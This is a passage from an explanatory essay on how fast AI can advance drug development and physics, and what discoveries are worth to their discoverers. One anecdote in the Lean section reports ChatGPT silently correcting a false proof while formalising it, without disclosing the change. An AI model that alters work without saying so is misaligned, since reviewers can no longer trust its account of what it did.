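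The FDA has changed some rules in ways that could shorten the biological stage. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out animal tests for antibody drugs and some others in favour of human cell models and computer simulations, and this could save part of the preclinical year. In November 2025 its leaders outlined a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments tailored to rare genetic diseases, under which good results in a handful of patients can support approval. That could remove years of waiting, but only for conditions where scientists already know which genetic fault to correct.

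In February 2026, the FDA's leaders said they would normally ask for one main trial before approval instead of two. Companies often run the two trials at the same time, so dropping one saves money and requires fewer patients but may not get the drug approved much sooner. None of these changes shortens the wait for outcomes in trials of slow diseases.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

By late 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug designed by AI, according to Rawat's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The closest to approval appears to be zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis that the Japanese drugmaker Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI. Takeda says that about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks,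 in a Phase III programme of nearly 3,000 people. In a later trial, the pill completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb. The FDA is due to decide whether to approve zasocitinib in the first quarter of 2027.

Approval of zasocitinib would be a limited milestone for AI. The drug blocks TYK2, the same protein that Sotyktu blocks, so AI helped make a better molecule for a target that researchers had already shown to work. Psoriasis is also an easy disease to test drugs on, because doctors can see within weeks whether the skin has cleared. The pill controls psoriasis but doesn't cure it.

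Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can choose a target. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Insilico Medicine's software proposed the target, a protein called TNIK that nobody had linked to fibrosis, and then designed a molecule to block it. The company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports that in an earlier trial, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. Existing drugs slow the disease without reversing it, so an improvement would be important. But the trial was small and short, and larger trials often fail to repeat such early results.

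The first patient in rentosertib's Phase III trial took the drug in September 2026. The trial will enrol 320 people and treat each for 52 weeks. Zuojun Xu, who leads it, expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well, so in 2029 or 2030. Each patient's treatment accounts for only one of those years. Recruiting patients, analysing the data and waiting for the regulator take up most of the rest, and better organisation could shorten all three. Narasimhan's figure of 60% may therefore overstate how much of the delay is biological, at least in this stage.

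Isomorphic Labs has no drug in trials yet, so it can't add to this record. In November 2025, Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told Tech Brew (2025) that it was "too early to call it" on whether AI-designed drugs were living up to expectations.

### Anthropic's partners and its mice

Anthropic published its own evidence on 27 October 2026, in a report on work with six drug developers. Most of the work is preclinical, and none of it has produced a drug tested in people. The most useful results came from improving molecules. At BigHat Biosciences, Claude worked with an automated laboratory that made and tested about 1,010 variants of two antibody fragments in ten weeks. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* reports that the best version of one, which targets cancer, bound more than ten times as tightly as the original. The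 best version of the other clumped more than 100 times more slowly. The laboratory results guided further designs, which did not happen in the binder study.

Scientists at Generate Biomedicines, another partner, used Claude to redesign part of CAR T-cell therapy, which engineers a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. One new design was about 70% shorter and killed tumour cells more efficiently in the laboratory, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic reports early progress in using Claude to accelerate drug development*. This leaves room for extra genetic instructions that might help the cells attack solid tumours. For Divergence Labs, also a partner, which works on food allergy, Claude generated about 35,000 antibody designs in a month. In early tests, 23 did one of the two jobs the treatment needs, and three of those appeared to be better than a standard medicine at removing an allergy-related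 molecule from immune cells.

The biggest time savings were in paperwork. At Enveda, a Claude-based system checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. It found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, flagged seven more, and cut the review from more than 25 hours to less than three. It also took four hours to draft a regulatory document that normally takes about three months, according to NDTV's *A One-Person Startup Just Got Bought By Anthropic*. These are the delays Narasimhan expects AI to remove. BMS has begun using Claude to compare trial plans and estimate their chances of success, but the two companies will not test until 2027 whether this leads to better decisions.

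With the report, Anthropic announced that in July it had bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company whose founder, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. Mithril's main project concerns LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy, a rare inherited disease in which muscle fibres are poorly anchored to the tissue around them. Mithril's antibodies attach to two targets at once, bridging the gap between the fibres and that tissue. The company went from the idea to promising results in mice in under 18 months.

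Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) reports that at about six weeks old, seven treated mice had nearly twice the grip strength of four untreated ones, and nearly twice the maximum force in one muscle. The effect is large, but the experiment was weak. The researchers assigned treatment by litter instead of at random, tested the treated mice between 126 and 161 days after the untreated ones, and moved the colony to another site in between. Any of these could have produced some of the difference. Anthropic's technical report recommends repeating the experiment with both groups at the same time and with the testers unaware of which mice had received the drug.

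The project also shows how AI's mistakes can reach a laboratory. Claude could process a 341-page production report in under eight minutes, but it also made errors. The team reviewed six of them, and at least three had gone to outside laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent. One was a request for too little material per tube, which someone caught before the filling began. Two errors about production data went unnoticed for more than four days.

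Mithril hopes to choose its drug candidates in 2027 and to begin human trials for the LAMA2 disease in late 2028 at the earliest. In the Eli Lilly model, the three trial phases and the review take eight years, so a drug on that schedule would reach patients in late 2036. Trials for rare diseases are often smaller and quicker, and the FDA's new pathways may help. At the usual pace, though, the first drug from Anthropic's own programme would arrive after the ten years Amodei has given for curing most disease.

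### The dispute over five to ten years

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said "That's complete BS" of a technology leader's claim that AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years, according to Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*. Vertex had asked about 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 drug compounds, and none produced a working drug. This is good evidence of the limits of the AI that companies have been selling to drugmakers. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast, which concerns a system that runs the whole research programme and would not be confined to one company's compounds.

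The cardiologist Eric Topol and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus object more generally that current models lack the deep understanding of cause and effect in biology that reliable cures would require, NDTV reports. Rentosertib's target may be a counterexample, and the Phase III trial will show whether the software picked a good target. But one success would not show that AI can find good targets reliably.

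Drugmakers have reasons to play down a technology that might replace much of what they sell, but they are hardly hostile to it. Boerner warned against talk of "curing cancer in our lifetime", but said at the same event that BMS was on its way to cutting development times by more than 30%. Amodei has become more confident in public. He told an interviewer that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", according to NDTV. His 2024 essay was more careful about all of these except perhaps cancer. Hassabis said in April 2025 that AI might help cure all disease within the next decade, as quoted in Xataka's *Los consejeros delegados de las farmacéuticas no se creen que la IA*.

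Whether these dates are possible depends largely on how long it takes to learn from a failed drug. Amodei assumes that researchers will need "a few tries" for each disease. Suppose a disease needs three, each building on the one before. If each drug takes a year from start to finish, as he hopes, the three attempts take three years. If the first two drugs each take three years to fail and the third takes Narasimhan's 7.2 years to succeed, the cure takes 13.2 years. Running thousands of projects at once would help with many diseases, because some first attempts would succeed, but it would do little for a disease that nobody understands until the early drugs have failed in patients.

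## What would AI need to discover new physics?

A new theory of physics has to match nature, just as a cure has to work in patients, and testing the theory sometimes requires a machine that takes decades to build. How much this slows AI down depends on what counts as a discovery, because people use "new physics" for four different achievements.

Physicists can derive a new consequence of a theory they already accept, such as a simpler formula for how known particles collide. They can find a pattern in existing data, as researchers did in 2017 when they used a neural network to find an unknown planet in old records from NASA's Kepler telescope. They can propose a new theory, as Einstein did with general relativity. Or they can observe something for the first time, as they did with the Higgs boson in 2012 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

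Reasoning alone can establish only the consequences of an accepted theory. If the theory is right and the mathematics is correct, the consequences follow, and nobody needs an instrument to check them. An AI could also spot a pattern or propose a theory without an instrument, but it would need observations to learn whether either was true. To observe a new phenomenon, it would need an instrument from the start.

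Patterns found in existing data need to be tested on new data, because a large enough search will always find some by chance. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only if chance would produce such a strong signal less than once in 3.5 million tries. If an AI tested 10 million independent patterns in data containing nothing new, about three would still be expected to pass by chance. Existing data are also incomplete. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, but each of the two largest detectors keeps data from only a few thousand of those crossings, and later analysis can't recover a strange event that was discarded.

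### Several theories, the same data

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning in a way that Newton's law of gravity and the known planets couldn't fully explain. The unexplained part is about 43 arcseconds a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier suggested that an unseen planet near the Sun was causing it. He had good reason to, since similar reasoning about Uranus had led astronomers to Neptune. In 1915 Einstein derived the 43 arcseconds from a new theory of gravity, without an extra planet.

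An unseen planet and Einstein's theory of gravity could each explain Mercury's orbit. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the data don't determine which theory is right. Astronomers had searched for the planet for decades without finding it. In 1919 they photographed a solar eclipse and saw that starlight bent by about the amount Einstein predicted, which is twice what Newton's theory gives.

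Hassabis has proposed testing for AGI by seeing whether an AI with the knowledge of 1901 could reach Einstein's results of 1905. To pass, the AI would have to produce a new theory of this kind, and it might well do so without any new experiment. But we could grade its theory only because a century of experiments has shown which theory was right. For an open question in physics, there is no known answer to check against.

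The next round of evidence in particle physics may be very expensive. Suppose a theory adds a heavy particle that interacts fairly strongly with the Higgs boson. As a rough guide, the new particle changes the strength of the Higgs boson's interactions with other particles by a fraction

shift ≈ (0.25 / M)²

where M is the new particle's mass in teraelectronvolts (TeV), the unit physicists use for the LHC's energies. A particle of 1 TeV causes a shift of about 6%, and one of 3 TeV about 0.7%. The LHC has measured the best-known of these interactions to within roughly 5 to 10%, so on this evidence a theory with a 3 TeV particle fits as well as a theory without one.

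CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider could tell them apart by measuring the best-known interaction to within about 0.2%. CERN's 2025 feasibility study estimated that the first stage would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs. Work on its 91-kilometre tunnel would start in the early 2030s, with the first collisions in the mid to late 2040s. Even if an AI proposed the correct theory tomorrow, physicists might wait 20 years for this evidence. Tomašev and colleagues add that researchers already compete for time on such facilities, so AI scientists would have to compete for it too.

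A clever theorist can sometimes find a cheaper test. In 2023, physicists in Colorado used trapped, charged molecules to look for a tiny imbalance in the electron's charge, with an apparatus that fitted in an ordinary laboratory. They found no imbalance, which ruled out some theories with particles too heavy for the LHC to make. An AI that was good at finding tests like this could speed up physics considerably, but some theories differ only at energies or distances that no small experiment can reach.

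### The gluon formula

The best-known physics result credited to AI is a consequence derived from existing theory. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To predict what happens when particles collide, physicists calculate scattering amplitudes, which give the probability of each outcome. The usual method adds up one diagram for each way the collision could happen, and the number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially as particles are added.

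Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, called positive and negative helicity. Textbook arguments suggest that if exactly one gluon is negative and the rest are positive, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception when the gluons' momenta line up in a certain way. The textbook arguments don't apply there because they would require dividing by zero.

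Three of the physicists, Andrew Strominger, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara, had already suspected that these amplitudes could exist. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) explains that the human authors worked out the cases up to six gluons by hand, and that the formula for six had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro greatly simplified these formulas, noticed a pattern and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. A more powerful internal system then worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The physicists spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

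People chose the problem, doubted the textbook argument and produced the examples that the pattern came from. The AI did the step they were stuck on, which an earlier version of ChatGPT had failed at the previous spring. Lupsasca, who works at OpenAI, calls the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics made by an AI. Strominger told the Harvard Gazette that his team might have found the trick the next day, or never.

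No collider could test this formula directly, because the alignment it needs is impossible in ordinary spacetime. The result applies to a mathematical version of spacetime with two dimensions of time, or to momenta that are complex numbers. Physicists study such cases because simple formulas in them can reveal hidden structure in the theory. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, had long thought that computers might take over the search for simple formulas, and he considers this example especially well suited to AI.

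The same group soon extended the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. They gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper, and it found the corresponding formula for gravitons and drafted a new paper. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that checking and writing up the results took much longer than producing the initial conjectures.

### Proofs that a computer can check

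OpenAI called the gluon proof "formal", but a member of a forum for people who write computer-checked proofs suspected that the physicists meant an ordinary written proof (Lean community, 2026). Lean is a programming language for proofs. Someone rewrites the argument as code, and the software rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. Many of the largest AI results of late 2026 came with Lean code.

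One of them concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found such a flow. A smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, which forms a shrinking, stretching vortex that spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof by far the most important yet found by AI, if it survives further scrutiny.

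OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working in parallel reached the proof in 88 hours. They produced about 130 billion tokens, the words and word fragments a language model writes. The unreleased model had no public price, but at an assumed $10 per million tokens, the output would cost $1.3 million. The agents also worked on other famous problems, and all the attempts together used about 300 billion tokens, or $3 million at the same price.

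Easier problems can cost far less. OpenAI estimated in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the tokens to solve ten other open problems would cost roughly $2,000 in total. That is about $200 per solution, but failed attempts would raise the figure. If finding those ten had meant trying 100 problems at $200 each, each success would have cost $2,000. At the assumed price, even the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost roughly a ten-thousandth as much as the new collider.

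Lean checks the code, but not whether the code matches the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors without mentioning the change, so the Lean proof was valid even though the written one was wrong.

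They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. At one step, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and reaches its result by a different calculation. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Mathematicians can therefore be confident in the theorem while still working out whether the paper explains it correctly.

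AI labs have recently produced a very large number of mathematics papers that people can barely follow, according to Hindustan Times. At a Royal Society meeting in October, Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, said the labs were doing only one part of the job.

Someone also has to confirm that the statement at the top of the code is the problem people wanted solved. This became the main difficulty with another OpenAI result, on Yang–Mills theory, the framework physicists use for every fundamental force except gravity. The theory's predictions match experiments extremely well, but nobody had proved that its equations define a consistent theory without approximations. Proving this is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The second half, the mass gap, is to prove that the theory has no massless particles.

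On 26 October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved the first half, that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, and on 10 November a committee of five physicists said they were satisfied. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The committee's statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), says that OpenAI's original formal theorem was a bit too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the work passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier research the proof relies on.

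Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result still doesn't solve half of the prize problem. The official description excludes proofs of "weak existence" unless they also establish important properties of the theory. Roughly, a weak-existence proof shows that some series of approximations has a limit but shows little about that limit. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description, nevertheless calls the proof a very important milestone. The disagreement is about which theorem the prize requires, so Lean can't settle it.

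Two more claims followed on 20 November, both made with Anthropic's Claude. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also claimed that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce a singularity with no outside force.

Reports differ on how thoroughly anyone has checked the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it. Three days later, the newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said that nobody outside the two teams had yet reported confirming that either formal statement correctly expressed the original problem. The Navier–Stokes claim is less secure because it depends on a numerical certificate that the team had not yet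 released. Alpöge concedes that he isn't yet expert in the parts of the Riemann argument that Claude worked out, so mathematicians may know that the hypothesis is true before anyone can explain why.

### What a proof leaves open about nature

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs don't show that nature does anything unexpected. Mathematicians and physicists don't expect a real fluid to reach infinite speed, as The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* notes. The Navier–Stokes equations treat water as continuous, an approximation that fails near a singularity because water is made of molecules. Witten expects the Yang–Mills proof to change little about how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. He thinks a proof of the mass gap would be different because it might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons, but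 he guesses that such a proof is far off.

OpenAI's October announcement went further, claiming an existence proof for "a unified completion of the Standard Model", as Woit quotes it in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. The Standard Model is the accepted theory of the known particles and every force except gravity. When the committee released the material, which it had marked as unassessed, Woit objected in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the theory, a type called SU(5), contained no Higgs field and so could not be a completion of the Standard Model. Even a perfect existence proof would not show that the theory describes our universe, and SU(5) has already failed to do so once.

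Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the original SU(5) theory in 1974. It was elegant, because it merged three forces into one, and it made a startling prediction that protons eventually fall apart. In its simplest form, the average proton would last at most about 10³¹ years. Nobody can wait that long, but a large tank of water contains so many protons that some should decay every year:

decays per year ≈ number of protons / average lifetime in years

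A tank with 3,300 tonnes of usable water holds about 10³³ protons, so the simplest version of the theory predicted that physicists would see about 100 proton decays a year. In the 1980s they watched a tank of about this size in an Ohio salt mine and found none, which showed that this version was wrong even though its mathematics was sound.

Other unified theories predict longer lifetimes. For a lifetime of 10³⁵ years, the same tank would produce about one decay a century. Japan's Hyper-Kamiokande detector, under construction since 2020, will monitor nearly 60 times as much water, which would give about one decay every two years. A superintelligent AI could help separate a real decay from background noise, but it couldn't make the protons decay sooner.

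### Materials, between proof and collider

Materials science lies between these extremes, because researchers can test many of its predictions within days using a furnace and an X-ray machine. A computer can estimate whether a proposed crystal would be stable by comparing its energy with that of other compounds made from the same elements. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME project used this approach to predict 2.2 million new crystals, and listed about 380,000 as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

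The same week, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported results from its A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them and X-ray the product. If a recipe fails, software picks another. The team said the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described the compounds as novel.

Other chemists disputed both claims of novelty. Leslie Schoop at Princeton, Robert Palgrave at University College London and their colleagues examined the A-Lab's data and concluded that it had made no new materials. Their main objection was that the predictions put different metal atoms in fixed positions, but in many real crystals these atoms swap places at random, and chemists already knew many of the disordered versions. The two kinds of crystal can give nearly identical X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab's software had picked the ordered one. This is another case of underdetermination, but a better measurement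 or a more careful analysis can often resolve it without a new collider.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The experiment supports that narrower claim, since the robots chose recipes, ran them and made compounds, although they were much less reliable at identifying what they had made. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Some of the listed compounds were minor variations on known materials, and others would be impractical because they contained scarce radioactive elements.

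Liam Fedus, a former research leader at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped lead GNoME, founded Periodic Labs in 2025 to combine AI reasoning with experiments. They raised $300 million to build robotic laboratories in which an AI proposes materials, tests them and learns from the results. One goal is to find a material that carries electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than today's superconductors can.

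A room-temperature superconductor is a good target for such a laboratory because success would be fairly easy to recognise. A superconductor loses all electrical resistance and expels magnetic fields, and ordinary equipment can measure both. In July 2023, researchers, most of them in South Korea, claimed that a cheap compound called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature. Laboratories around the world made their own samples, and within about a month they had traced the apparent loss of resistance to an impurity.

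## What is a cure or a new physical theory worth, and who is paid for it?

A cure for cancer would be worth tens of trillions of dollars to the people it saved, but its discoverer would receive only a small part of that. Economists call a discovery's total benefit to everyone its social value, and the part the discoverer receives as income its captured value. Altman's suggestion that faster science may surpass every other effect of AGI is about social value. Investors in a data centre need captured value, because a lab has to repay them in money.

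### Putting a price on longer life

Economists estimate the value of longer life from the choices people make about small risks. Suppose workers want an extra $500 a year to take a job with an added 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident each year. Among 10,000 such workers, one more will die each year on average, and together they receive an extra $5 million. Economists then put the value of a statistical life at $5 million. This figure is the total that many people accept for taking a small risk each, not an amount for which any one of them would agree to die.

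Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, start by valuing a life at $6.3 million, a figure the US Environmental Protection Agency has used, and spread that value over the years of the life. In their main calculation, a year of life is worth about $373,000 to a 50-year-old man who earns $60,000. This is far more than his pay because it includes the value of his free time, and because people usually value what they buy at more than its price. Years in poor health are worth less.

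They then add up the gains for present and future generations in the United States. A permanent 1% fall in cancer deaths is worth nearly $500 billion, a 10% fall $4.7 trillion, and a complete cure about $50 trillion, all in 2004 dollars. By these figures, spending an extra $100 billion on cancer would be worthwhile even if it had only a one in five chance of cutting deaths by 1%.

The estimates leave out people in other countries and any improvement in patients' quality of life, so in those respects they are too low. But they also leave out the cost of treatment. Murphy and Topel value the fall in American death rates between 1970 and 2000 at $95 trillion, and calculate that growth in medical spending offset 36% of that gain. For women over 65, the extra spending exceeded the value of the added years of life, though some of it will have improved their health rather than lengthened their lives.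 A cancer cure that required years of expensive care for each patient could be worth much less than $50 trillion.

Slower ageing could be worth more than a cancer cure, because it would delay many diseases at once. Ellison, Scott and Sinclair (2021), in *All's Well That Ages Well*, estimate that an extra year of life is worth about $258,000 to a 60-year-old if health keeps declining at the usual pace. If slower ageing adds that year, the gain is worth about $379,000, because the person is also healthier in the years before. Across the US population, including people not yet born, they estimate that slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy is worth $37.6 trillion, and enough to add ten years, $366.8 trillion.

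These totals are not directly comparable with the $50 trillion for cancer, because Ellison and colleagues use a higher value of a statistical life, $11.5 million. Murphy and Topel say readers can scale their results, and scaling the cancer figure to $11.5 million gives about $91 trillion. The newer model suggests a similar total, roughly $75 trillion to $85 trillion, since in it ending cancer is worth about twice as much as one year of slower ageing to people aged 60 or under. The two studies use related methods, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring. Both results depend heavily on the value they assign to a statistical life.

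The ten-year figure is nearly three times the total net worth of American households at the end of 2020, which was about $130 trillion. It can exceed household wealth because it mostly reflects the value of time and health, which is spread over many decades and over people who don't exist yet, and which nobody could collect. In *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, Scott, Ashwin and colleagues value one extra year of life from slower ageing at about 4 to 5% of national income annually across a range of countries.

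### How much innovators keep

In NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies outside farming had kept about 2.2% of the value of the new technology they introduced since the Second World War. He counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk. Innovators captured about 7% of the benefit in the first year, and their extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors copied or improved on the product. After ten years they were keeping less than 1%, while customers continued to benefit.

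Nordhaus used his measurements of how much value innovators keep to explain part of the internet share bubble. If technology companies could have kept 90% of the value they created, the $6 trillion rise in their share prices between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense. At the rates he had measured, the rise should have been about $400 billion. Investors may have correctly judged that the technology was valuable but overestimated how much of that value the companies would keep. Investors in AI science could make the same mistake.

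Drugmakers usually keep more than 2.2% of the value their drugs create, because a patent stops others from selling the same molecule. Campbell, Wagner and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in *What Proportion of the Total Value Generated by New Drugs Accrues to Manufacturers?* Manufacturers' average share was 16.9% in the studies that valued health by what people would pay for it. The average rose to 42.8% when the review included estimates that also account for fixed health budgets. If a hospital system cuts other care to afford a new drug, the harm to patients who lose that care offsets some of the drug's benefit, so the manufacturer's income is a larger share of the net benefit.

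Estimates vary widely for the share of a drug's or vaccine's social value that its maker captures. Philipson, Fendrick and colleagues (2025), in *COVID-19 Biopharmaceutical Innovation and Industry Appropriation*, list 24% for statins, which lower cholesterol, and 1.8% for childhood vaccines. They calculate that the makers of COVID-19 vaccines captured at most 0.2 to 2.6%, even when all their sales revenue counts as profit. For HIV drugs, Philipson and Jena (2005), in *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?*, found 5%, while Michael Kremer and Christopher Snyder later found 44%.

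Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers value the benefit. The Milken Institute's *Who Gains More From Medical Innovation* offers a simple version of the HIV calculation. If a million patients each gain ten years, and a year is worth $100,000, the drugs are worth $1 trillion. Sales of $4 billion a year are equivalent to about $50 billion up front, or 5% of that value. If a year were worth only $20,000, the same sales would be 25%.

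The drug industry benefits from low estimates, which support the argument that drugmakers earn little compared with what they contribute. Regeneron, which made a COVID-19 treatment, helped fund Philipson and Fendrick, and Campbell and Wagner work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry-backed research group. Still, most of the estimates are well below half. The highest estimate Philipson and colleagues list is for the breast cancer drug trastuzumab, whose maker kept 24% to 71% of the value, depending on how much society is willing to pay for better health.

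### From $4.7 trillion to a yearly income

Suppose an AI lab discovers a drug that permanently prevents 10% of American cancer deaths. About 600,000 Americans die of cancer each year, so the drug would save about 60,000 people a year. Murphy and Topel value that reduction in deaths at $4.7 trillion, which is equivalent to about $165 billion a year forever at an interest rate of 3.5%.

Insurers could not pay anything like $165 billion a year, which is more than a third of what Americans spent on all retail prescription drugs in 2023. If doctors instead had to treat three patients to save one, and insurers paid $150,000 per patient, insurers would spend $27 billion a year. That is close to the 2024 worldwide sales of Keytruda, the best-selling cancer drug.

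The manufacturer would receive about half of the $27 billion, or $13.5 billion, if it kept the same share as US manufacturers did in 2020. The think tank ITIF (2023) reports that this share fell from 66.8% of drug spending in 2013 to 49.5% in 2020, as insurers, wholesalers and other middlemen took more. If a rival then launched a similar drug, took half the patients and forced prices down by a third, the manufacturer's revenue would fall to $4.5 billion. Producing the drug for the remaining patients would cost about $1 billion, if production took 15% of revenue at the original price, the proportion that *Surplus Appropriation from R&D and Health Care Technology Assessment Procedures* assumes for HIV drugs.

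| Step | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Value of the lives saved | $165 billion |
| Spending by insurers and patients | $27 billion |
| Manufacturer's sales with no rival | $13.5 billion |
| Discoverer's sales with one rival | $4.5 billion |
| Discoverer's income after production costs | $3.5 billion |

This income would last only as long as the patent. A US patent runs for 20 years from filing, and on the Eli Lilly figures, preclinical work, trials and review take nine of them. That leaves 11 years of protected sales, though extensions can add a few more. Prices typically fall by about 85% when generic copies arrive. Eleven years of income at $3.5 billion a year is worth about $32 billion at launch, or 0.7% of the social value. Without the rival, the share would be about 2.2%, which matches Nordhaus's average by coincidence.

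These prices and patient numbers are assumptions, and sales abroad would add to the income. The discoverer would have to pay for its research and its failed drugs. Still, $3.5 billion a year would make this one of the world's best-selling drugs.

AI could raise or lower what a discoverer earns from a drug. A patent runs from filing, so cutting three years from development would give the discoverer 14 years of protected sales instead of 11. But AI would also help competitors. Once a first drug has shown that blocking a certain protein works, a rival can ask an AI to design a different molecule that blocks the same protein, much as zasocitinib followed Sotyktu. The first drug may therefore face a rival sooner, even though its patent covers more years of sales.

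### Why a law of physics earns almost nothing

People trade money against risk every day, which gives economists some basis for valuing a year of life. Economists have no comparable way to value a new physical theory, because nobody can predict what machines, if any, it will make possible. A theory that matters only at energies far beyond any collider might satisfy a very old curiosity but have no practical use.

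Even a useful theory would earn its discoverer little. Richard Nelson pointed out in 1959 that basic research does the most good when everyone can use the results, while a company that pays for research needs to keep others from using them freely. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave three reasons why private companies spend too little on research. The results are uncertain, and the company can charge for only some of the benefit. Knowledge also doesn't wear out with use, so any price high enough to reward the discoverer keeps some people from using it. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for the most basic research.

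Patents don't pay physicists for new theories, because American law doesn't allow patents on laws of nature. Even if it did, the patents would often expire before anyone made money from the theory. Einstein published general relativity in 1915, so a 20-year patent on it would have run out in 1935, 43 years before the first GPS satellite went into orbit. GPS has to account for the theory because the satellites' clocks run about 38 microseconds a day faster than clocks on the ground, mainly because gravity is weaker up there. If engineers ignored the difference, positions would drift by about 11 kilometres a day. The people who made money from satellite navigation had nothing to do with discovering general relativity.

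The delay alone would put off most investors. Suppose a theory were certain to create $1 trillion of value 60 years from now. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year would pay about $3.3 billion today for all of that value, or about $72 million if the discoverer could capture only Nordhaus's 2.2% of it. With a real theory, the value would also be uncertain.

Governments therefore pay for most basic physics, and for much of the basic biology behind new drugs. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that private companies do virtually all modern drug development but rely greatly on publicly funded research. AI labs benefit from this research too, since publicly funded laboratories produced most of the protein measurements that made AI so good at predicting protein shapes.

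Prizes are too small to change this. At the price assumed earlier, OpenAI's successful Navier–Stokes attempt would cost $1.3 million, which is more than the $1 million Clay prize. OpenAI presumably had other reasons to try. A famous proof advertises the model to paying customers, and work on problems whose solutions a computer can check may help train the next model. The advertising may justify spending a few million dollars on a discovery, but not 15 billion francs on a collider.

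Materials are an exception, because an inventor can patent a new substance or a way of making it. A company that found a practical room-temperature superconductor could license it to makers of power cables and medical scanners. This helps explain why investors put $300 million into Periodic Labs, even though its scientists work on problems close to basic physics.

### How an AI lab could charge for science

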